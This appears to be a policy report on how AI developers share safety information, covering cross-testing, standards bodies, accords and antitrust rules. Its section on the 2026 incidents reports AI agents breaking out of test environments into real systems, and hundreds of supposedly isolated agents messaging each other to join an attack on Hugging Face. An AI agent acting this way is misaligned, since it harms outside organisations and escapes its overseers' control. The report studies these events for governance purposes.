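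Ehsan infers that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary. Two companies did it voluntarily in the 2025 exercise, but they tested models that were already on the market, so no warning could come in time to make a release look reckless. His argument is stronger for pre-release tests, which could prevent the most harm.

Another explanation is the work involved. In 2025 Bowman and colleagues already expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers with less effort. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one such release, Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models.

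A developer can run an open-source tool on its unreleased model without asking permission or revealing anything, so open tools spread methods better than cross-testing does. But Anthropic doesn't learn what Google found when it used them, and a company that dislikes its result can keep it private. In November 2026, much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

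### Joint papers and government testers

Researchers from competing laboratories also write papers together. In July 2025, a group that included people from OpenAI and Anthropic published one on monitoring the reasoning text of AI models for signs of bad intentions. They considered the method effective but fragile, and recommended that developers invest in it and consider how their decisions about a model might make its reasoning harder to monitor.

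Such a paper can influence companies that had no part in writing it, and critics can later ask whether the authors' employers followed the advice. The authors may also have shared useful information while drafting it. But readers learn little about any one company's model from a recommendation that everyone can sign. The cross-tests went further on the same subject when OpenAI found that Opus 4's reasoning revealed less than o3's. Anthropic could investigate that finding, but from the paper alone it would have learned only that the problem might arise.

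Government institutes can see models that rivals can't. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. According to NIST, which houses the American institute, the testers shared their findings with OpenAI before the launch and also published a report. OpenAI therefore had a chance to act on the findings before release. Anthropic and Google could learn from the published findings, but the published account contains no mention of an early warning to them.

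An institute that tests several companies' models could pass safety findings between them. If British testers found the same weakness in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, they could advise Google to look for it without naming either company. Google would get the warning without learning how advanced its rivals' unreleased models were. It is not publicly known whether the institutes do this. They may have promised confidentiality, and developers might give them less access if they expected them to share findings with rivals.

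Private evaluators could play a similar role. Apollo Research helped OpenAI design its deception tests, and Anthropic thanked Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn for helping make the 2025 exercise possible. People who work with several developers can carry good methods between them, even when their contracts prevent them from sharing results. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place evaluators inside their companies, where they would see more but would probably face stricter secrecy.

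The government route can close for political reasons that have nothing to do with the companies. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that in October 2026 Britain's AI minister said the country's institute would keep its access to unreleased models after a White House hold.

### From a project to a channel

The 2025 exercise shows that rivals can give each other detailed criticism. A standing channel would have to do this repeatedly, and preferably before a model's release. No known arrangement clearly provides such criticism both repeatedly and before release.

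| Route | Regular? | Covers unreleased models? | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cross-tests | No, one exercise | No | Detailed findings about its own models |
| Deal discussed in 2026 | Unknown | No, under the reported terms | Nothing, unless the companies completed it |
| Joint papers | No | Not usually | Shared views, at the same time as the public |
| Open-source tests | Available at any time | Yes, if the developer runs them | The method, and results only if published |
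| Government tests | Repeated for some developers | Yes | Whatever the institute publishes or passes on |

Regular testing would let each company check whether the other had fixed the problems it found. After a single exercise, Anthropic had to either test again or take OpenAI's word that GPT-5 had stopped helping with dangerous requests. Regular testing would also make it harder for either company to drop out quietly. If the two had promised a report every August, a missing report in 2026 would have needed an explanation.

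The companies would also need to agree on some of the tests. In 2025 each used its own software and scoring, and neither could make precise comparisons. A shared set of tests would show whether models were improving from year to year, though developers could train their models to pass those tests. A sensible arrangement would probably combine a fixed set with new tests that each company keeps secret until it uses them.

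Developers find it harder to agree to let rivals test models before release. If Anthropic had tested GPT-5 in July 2025, it could have warned OpenAI in time to change the model or delay the launch, but it would also have learned how good GPT-5 was before OpenAI's customers did. This is a likely reason the 2025 exercise and the reported 2026 terms both covered only models already on sale. An independent tester could run a rival's tests on an unreleased model and give the results only to the developer, so that the rival wouldn't learn how good the model was.

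Finally, the companies would have to decide about publication before they saw the results. If each could veto a report about its own models, the public would read only about the tests that went well and think the models safer than they were. A rule letting the tester publish after, say, 90 days would avoid this and still leave time to fix a dangerous flaw. It would also make taking part stronger evidence of good intent than it was in 2025, because each company would be agreeing in advance to let bad results be published.

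## Whether rivals told each other about the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed a security incident involving their own AI agents. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and had signed its agreement on sharing safety information by March 2025. If one company's agents reach real computer systems from inside a test, its rivals can use that information because they run similar tests. The incidents can therefore help show whether the companies' channels for sharing such information worked.

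OpenAI's case has the clearest dates. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

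On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. Google confirmed one in September, after press reports about a test in May.

| Company | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Longest lead a private warning could have given |
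|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 26 August for the detailed reports | About five weeks, for the details |
| Anthropic | From April | By 30 July at the latest | 30 July | Up to four months |
| Meta | By 5 August | By 5 August at the latest | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google | May | By September at the latest | September, first through the press | Up to five months |

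None of these dates shows whether a rival heard about an incident before the public did, and some news coverage does not address the question. Infosecurity Magazine, for instance, mentions the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as background to the White House Accord but does not say whether the companies had warned each other.

### What an early warning could have prevented

Several of the tests involved the same outside evaluation firm or similar misconfigurations. A test of hacking ability is supposed to run against imitation targets, but an agent in a misconfigured environment may reach real systems and treat them as part of the exercise. When one company makes such a mistake, the others have good reason to check their own set-up.

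If Anthropic had noticed the first break-in in April and warned the other FMF members to make sure their test environments couldn't reach outside systems, the warning would have come before Google's test in May and OpenAI's in July. Checking might have taken each company's engineers a few days, and the warning would have revealed almost nothing about how good Anthropic's models were at hacking.

A company's own failures are usually among the most damaging things it can tell a rival. This one would have been less damaging than most, because Anthropic could have described the fault in the test without describing what its model did. It would still have had some reason to hesitate, because its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission and a dated message to competitors would have been evidence of when Anthropic knew.

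All of this depends on Anthropic having known about the break-ins in April. The tests went back that far, but its staff may have discovered them much later, perhaps when they reviewed old records in July. Such slow detection is quite plausible, since OpenAI needed a week to connect its agents with an attack that the victim had already made public. If Anthropic did find out late, it could not have warned Google in time, even under a sharing agreement.

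The evaluation firm may have been better placed to give a warning than any of its clients. If a firm discovers that it set up one developer's test wrongly, it can correct the mistake for every client, or tell them all to check, without naming the developer or saying what the model did. Its contracts might require it to keep each client's results secret, but they probably wouldn't stop it from admitting its own error. It might not want to admit the error, though, because it could lose clients.

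When rivals share a firm, it is also harder to tell whether they told each other about an incident. If Google had tightened its test environment in June, it could have learned of the problem from Anthropic, from the firm or from its own staff.

The FMF's agreement would probably have allowed such a warning. A badly configured test fits only loosely into the agreement's category of vulnerabilities, because it is not exactly a flaw in a model. But agents that break into a real company have shown they can carry out cyberattacks and act on their own, and both count as capabilities of concern. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could probably still keep an incident to itself for months without breaking the agreement.

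### What silence can show

Since the FMF's channel is confidential, the four companies could have warned each other without the public ever hearing of it.

OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, Anthropic disclosed its break-ins on 30 July, and Meta followed on 5 August. This order would be expected if OpenAI had called its fellow members and they had searched their own records, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI did so. Anthropic and Meta could have started searching because they read the news about Hugging Face. They may also have found it easier to publish bad news while a rival was getting most of the attention.

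Another reason Google's case is hard to interpret is that it confirmed the May incident only after journalists had written about it. This suggests that Google either learned of the incident late or preferred not to tell the public, but neither is strong evidence of what it told its rivals. A company that wants to avoid publicity may still be willing to talk to competitors in confidence, or it may worry that any competitor it tells could tell a journalist.

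Each company could easily clear this up by stating the date it first told the other FMF members about its incident, or stating that it did not tell them. The date would not help an attacker. It would fit naturally in a detailed incident report, since these already tend to include the dates of discovery and containment.

### Three companies that were already talking

The best-known response to the incidents began before they were public. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). That was the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so Hassabis can hardly have been reacting to the news. He wanted the United States to lead the body but did not want a new federal agency. According to ETV Bharat's *Google,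 OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it could be either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA.

Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, to lower the risk of something going badly wrong. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists his three steps:

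- Developers would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their work.
- The industry would adopt common safety standards.
- Countries would coordinate on how fast AI progresses.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct, and linked to his own proposal.

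Evaluators with that kind of access could help establish who knew what and when. They might not be free to tell Google about an incident at Anthropic, but someone who works inside Anthropic every day would know roughly when its staff discovered a break-in and could later confirm or dispute the company's account. Outsiders now mostly have to rely on the companies for those dates.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Amodei was therefore calling publicly for a kind of coordination that his own company had already begun in private.

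Three fierce competitors held these talks in private before the press reported them, so the lack of public news about private warnings is weak evidence that none were given. Still, drafting common standards is easier than admitting a failure, and a company can discuss how everyone should report incidents without disclosing its own.

The three companies were taking up Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and according to ETV Bharat the company holds that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Meta could still pass on a warning, and it remains a party to the FMF's agreement. However, a company with that view has less reason to make a habit of warning others.

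### The planned standards authority

On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies were pressing ahead with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to establish it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, Stan reports. According to 李, the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some of the companies' representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

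Two of the authority's planned tasks could affect whether rivals warn each other. It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, and it would define what the companies' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice. Many of those commitments are vague. At Seoul in 2024, for example, developers promised only to work toward sharing information, so a company could claim to have kept the promise just by attending meetings. The authority could turn that promise into a rule that a member must alert the others within a week whenever a model gets out of its test environment.

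The effect of incident reports would depend largely on who receives them, which the published accounts don't specify. One possible rule would require a company to notify the authority within three days, and the authority would then send every member a short alert without naming the company. If that rule had existed in April, and Anthropic had noticed its first break-in then, Google would have received the alert before its May test or early in May. A rule that only required companies to publish a yearly summary would have changed nothing for Google or OpenAI.

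Stan reports that the plan also does not yet set out any enforcement powers. Without them, a member that hid an incident would risk embarrassment and perhaps expulsion, and only if somebody found out. That threat is weak when few people know about an incident, which is also when the temptation to stay silent is strongest.

The working group was also debating whether the authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members think it has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The group had not decided how the two would divide the work. An authority that tested models from several developers could see when two companies' models had the same problem, and could correct its own test set-up without either company's permission.

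People considered for the top positions include two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, for chief executive, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for chair. The possible scientific advisers are closer to the incidents. One is Beth Barnes, who founded METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another is Paul Christiano, who knows the field very well and advises the government's testing office. He recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would be advising on standards for a company to which he has a formal tie. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

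By early December 2026 the authority still had no confirmed launch, though it was not yet late by its own timetable. Hassabis had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August. At Buckingham Palace on 4 December he backed AI principles that King Charles was launching with industry support, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under the principles, AI developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation and are no substitute for the body he proposed in July.

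### What the White House Accord requires companies to tell each other

The Accord that six companies signed on 29 September has four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The first layer includes making sure that models don't hack into technical systems or enter them in unintended ways, plainly a response to incidents like those of the summer.

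All of this information moves upward inside one company. If Google's auditor found that a test environment could reach real systems, the finding would go to Google's board, and none of the four layers would pass it to Meta. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor either, though two signatories might hire the same one. That auditor would be in much the same position as the evaluation firm that several developers shared.

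The Accord's only provision about contact between the companies is their promise to meet regularly on standards. Engineers could tell each other about incidents at these meetings, but a company could attend all of them and help write the standards without ever mentioning its own failures. The Center for AI Safety points out that the other commitments go little further than what frontier developers had already promised. The Accord also states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. That principle is close to the position of Zuckerberg, who signed the Accord and described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards.

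The companies met administration officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines, which CNA lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce how it plans to introduce controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

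None of these milestones concerns companies informing one another, so they can decide whether to do it. Each signatory will build its own controls against the same kind of accident at about the same time, so they would have obvious reasons to share what they learn. The regular meetings would give them the opportunity.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

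### What the Paris Call adds

The Paris Call of 9 November more explicitly mentions the sharing of incident information "between AI companies". The Dutch government published its full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It covers serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. An agent that escaped from a test but did no damage could count as an early sign of serious harm.

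The text's commitment on incidents is weak. Policymakers, researchers and developers declare themselves committed in general to information sharing and early warning, but on incidents the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A developer that had told its rivals nothing about a break-in could honestly sign this. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, described it more firmly, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents.

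The call is more useful for testing. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include testing protocols and tools. If the repository included a well-checked description of how to run a hacking test safely, developers could copy the set-up instead of each making its own mistakes. The public would see the description at the same time as developers, but that hardly matters for advice of this kind.

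The signatories also see value in a common way of classifying incidents. Those classifications affect who gets a warning. Suppose one company counts an incident as serious only if an agent damages a real system, while another counts any contact with such a system. If both promise to report serious incidents, the first will not report some events that the second would report the same day.

Sources disagree about who signed the Paris Call. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. According to BetaKit, the call remained open to new endorsements, which may explain the additional states on the Dutch list. Both lists include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. Neither list includes Google or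 Meta.

The table shows which channels and agreements connect the main companies. The four with incidents in 2026 come first.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Standards authority talks | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
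| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes |

The four companies whose agents got loose already had a common channel at the time. So if they failed to warn each other, another forum with the same members would not by itself have helped, but an enforced duty to report could have.

### Is self-regulation a substitute or a first step?

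Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised letting laboratories police themselves. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Such critics worry that legislators may feel less need to pass a law when they see an industry body at work, even if it has no power over its members.

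The companies can reply that they asked for government involvement first and that the administration told them to find a consensus. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulatory body. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Rules that companies have tried out could make better laws than rules written from scratch.

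That reply is partly fair, but the companies may lose interest in a law once they have their own authority and the public is less alarmed. A good test of that interest will be whether they support a specific bill that requires them to report incidents by a deadline and penalizes them if they don't.

On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies notify it rapidly of incidents or face significant penalties. The same day, it released a review of a case in which an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. It called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). That criticism concerns what the public and the authorities learned, so it doesn't show what OpenAI told its rivals, but it is a reason not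 to rely on developers to decide how much to disclose.

A legal duty would have limits too. Companies would notify the Australian government, so Anthropic or Google would benefit only if officials passed the lesson on. Piper Alderman, a law firm, notes that the announcement does not address how far the authorities could use a company's disclosures against it. If they could use everything, companies would probably report only what the law demands. The review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, which might reduce that problem. The plan also has no starting date and does not define which companies it covers, so an industry body could well have working rules sooner.

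Other critics worry about competition. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the standards authority would become a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models in particular would have little say in its standards. Suppose that testing and auditing a model to the authority's standard costs $2 million. Google could easily afford that, but a start-up that has raised $20 million would spend a tenth of its money on it. The standard would be voluntary, but if banks and hospitals began to buy only audited models, the start-up would have little choice but to pay for the audit.

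The authority is also to set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and its founders, three of the leading developers, would run it. Even acting in good faith, they might choose tests that suit the way they build models, since those are the tests they know. The chief executives agreed in September to slow down, and critics have already called that agreement a cartel, IBTimes Australia reports.

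The planned scope of the assessments is the best answer so far to concerns about entry barriers. The working group does not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Small companies would then face no costs at the start.

A narrow scope is a drawback for incident warnings, however. A small developer may use the same evaluation firm as OpenAI and make the same mistake in setting up a test, with fewer people who might notice. Meta, which would also be outside at first, has already had an incident. The authority could avoid this problem by auditing only the most capable models but sending alerts to any developer that runs agents in tests. Checking a test environment after an alert takes a few days of work, which even a start-up can manage.

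## What competition law allows rivals to tell each other

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about attempts to copy their models, but held some back because they were unsure what competition law allowed. US competition law, also called antitrust law, generally lets rivals warn each other about attacks and weaknesses. It is much stricter about agreements on prices, output or the pace of development, even if their purpose is safety.

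The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two ways courts decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. If rivals fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or restrict output purely to limit competition, a court won't ask whether the agreement harmed anyone. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, looking at why the companies made the agreement and weighing its benefits for competition against its harms.

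Good intentions may not protect an agreement between rivals to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to race less because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

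Rivals who exchange information without agreeing on conduct can still do the same damage as if they had agreed. American courts usually judge such exchanges by the rule of reason. For example, OpenAI and Google might both plan to release a model in March, mainly because each fears that the other will be first. If each learns that the other won't be ready before June, both can delay until then, and customers wait three months longer although neither company has promised anything. News of a planned price rise weakens competition in the same way. A report that a certain prompt defeats safety filters, by contrast, gives neither company a reason to compete less hard.

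The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that enforcers can therefore pursue an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are strictest about commercially sensitive information, such as planned prices and output. A company can break the rule by listening to a rival's plans without objecting. An exchange that restricts competition may still be lawful if it brings technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

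### Which American guidance still stands

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce American antitrust law, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity in April 2014. It is the closest thing to official guidance on sharing information about AI threats. The statement concluded that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. It covered technical material, such as defensive measures and the signatures software uses to recognise an attack. Its conclusion does not extend to sharing information about prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans.

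The statement's reasoning fits jailbreaks well because they resemble attack signatures. But it doesn't settle whether companies may discuss their models' abilities, release dates or pace of development. The statement also describes only how the two agencies intend to use their own powers. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their damages.

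The two agencies also had broader guidelines from 2000 for collaborations among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter by the commentator aicentral, points out that the guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No new guidelines were publicly known by early December.

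The withdrawal left the 2014 cybersecurity statement in place. On 17 September 2026 Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, spoke of that guidance as current and said the administration was considering whether to update it for AI, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. Companies would still have to consider state antitrust enforcement. Attorneys general from eleven states and the District of Columbia have opposed exceptions for particular industries and singled out information sharing for attention, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

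A company can also ask about a specific plan before carrying it out. The Justice Department answers in a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. The Justice Department has resumed issuing these letters (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026, *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*). Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that both procedures often take months, which is too slow when the need is urgent. The delay is a serious problem for a company whose agents have just escaped from a test, but much less of a problem for a standing channel, since the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year preparing its agreement anyway.

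The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection, though Holland & Knight describes it as only partial. Courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in time face ordinary instead of triple damages. Anthropic and OpenAI might use the Act to develop safety tests together, but it would help much less with a promise to slow down.

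### Five examples from safe to risky

These ratings are judgements based on the distinctions above. No American court is publicly known to have decided a case about any of the five between AI developers.

| What passes between the rivals | Antitrust risk | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Low | Send the prompt and the repair, without product plans |
| An attacker's account data | Low to moderate | Send technical traces, and let each company decide whom to block |
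| A dangerous-capability result on an unreleased model | Moderate | Describe the danger and the test, without the model's other abilities or schedule |
| A release date | High | Announce it publicly |
| An agreement to slow training | Very high | Let each company set its own pace, or ask the government for a rule |

A jailbreak is safe to share because the recipient mainly uses it to repair a product. Customers of both companies benefit, and neither company has promised to do anything. The remaining risk is that companies outside the group will object to being excluded. If six large developers exchanged every serious jailbreak but refused to let a capable start-up join, the start-up could argue that they were using safety as an excuse to exclude it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software weaknesses, already faces a version of this complaint. aicentral cites an argument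 in the journal ProMarket that Glasswing might violate Section 1, and notes that Glasswing's members get exclusive access to a powerful model.

An attacker's internet addresses and habits are the kind of technical data the 2014 statement covers. But an attacker may also be a paying customer, and customer lists are commercially sensitive. The legal risk is greater if the companies agree on how to respond. Google makes its own decision when Anthropic describes a suspicious group of accounts and Google searches its own records and closes some. But if the two agree not to serve a certain firm, a court might treat that agreement as a boycott.

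A dangerous-capability result is harder to classify, because it helps a rival prepare its safeguards but also reveals something about the sender's next product. According to Mondaq, discussions of model capabilities come closer to breaking competition law than reports of weaknesses do, because they can affect product design and strategy. A court would probably weigh the safety benefit against that effect, and the companies would have a stronger case if they had shared only what the recipient needed for its safeguards.

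Knowing a release date does little to help a rival fix anything, but the rival can use it to time its own release. Developers may sometimes have a safety reason to disclose a date, for instance if a new model is so good at hacking that others need to strengthen their defences first. But hospitals and power companies would need that warning as much as OpenAI would, which is an argument for telling the public.

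Companies that agreed to slow training would be promising each other to produce less or to produce later, which goes beyond exchanging information. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such an agreement as a plain restriction of output, and that even a compelling safety reason would then be unlikely to make it lawful. Each company may slow down on its own, and several may fund safety research together while setting their own timetables.

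American law can permit a restraint on competition that is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. A promise not to publish a jailbreak until every member has had 30 days to fix it probably qualifies, since members might not share jailbreaks otherwise. A ban on releasing new models during those 30 days would be much harder to justify as necessary for that sharing. A shared checkpoint falls between these, such as a rule that any model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass agreed tests before release. It is easier to defend the more closely it follows from the testing, and harder if it mainly serves to slow every member's releases.

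### The dispute over an exemption

In his essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, on 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He cited airlines as an example of companies that help each other with safety, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

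The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep newcomers out while the exemption freed the incumbents from competing with each other. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

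Former Democratic officials were no keener on an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security doesn't need one because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products.

Amodei and Lehane can both be right, because they were describing different activities. Lehane was talking about companies discussing safety and helping each other with it, which the 2014 statement and the rule of reason leave ample room for. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development, and he acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of this were "legally challenging". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for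 a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson's warning applies most strongly to a request like that, and is a weak objection to Anthropic sharing a jailbreak with Google.

Most specialists seem to favour guidance over an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unsigned answers from antitrust experts chosen by the Chamber, a business lobby. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert recalled that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, but still preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to withdraw if it turns out badly.

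### The Banks and Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed a limited exemption before Amodei's essay. They introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the same day. In a press release, both senators stressed foreign theft of American technology, and Schiff listed distillation first among the risks (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

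The bill covers more than distillation. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control over AI systems, and threats from foreign adversaries. A warning that agents had broken out of a test environment would therefore probably count as information about loss of control.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would give companies a defence in court, but not complete immunity. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a company would have to prove that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the conduct. Price-fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal, and companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any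 coordinated action, according to the Act's *One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

The bill's condition that a company act only for security could cause trouble in the case its sponsors emphasise, where a rival copies a company's models. OpenAI has a safety reason to stop such copying, but it also wants to protect its income. A customer who lost access after a shared warning could argue that protecting income was the real motive. Since the bill covers threat information and related assistance, it would probably not protect a general agreement to slow training.

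In mid-September one unnamed person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposed exemption had become part of an annual defence bill. In early December it was still unclear whether that bill would pass. The House had passed its version, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on opening debate, short of the 60 votes required. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that might combine the defence bill with government funding. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the negotiators had not yet released a text. People outside the talks therefore could not tell whether the exemption was still included. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption by early January, its sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress.

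### The law on sharing cyber threats

For ordinary cybersecurity, Congress has already written the kind of protection that Banks and Schiff want for AI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. Indicators include technical signs of an attack and descriptions of security weaknesses.

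Companies that exchange such information for a cybersecurity purpose don't violate federal antitrust law. If someone sues a company for sharing or receiving it under the Act's rules, the court must dismiss the case. Before sharing, companies have to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act doesn't exempt price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

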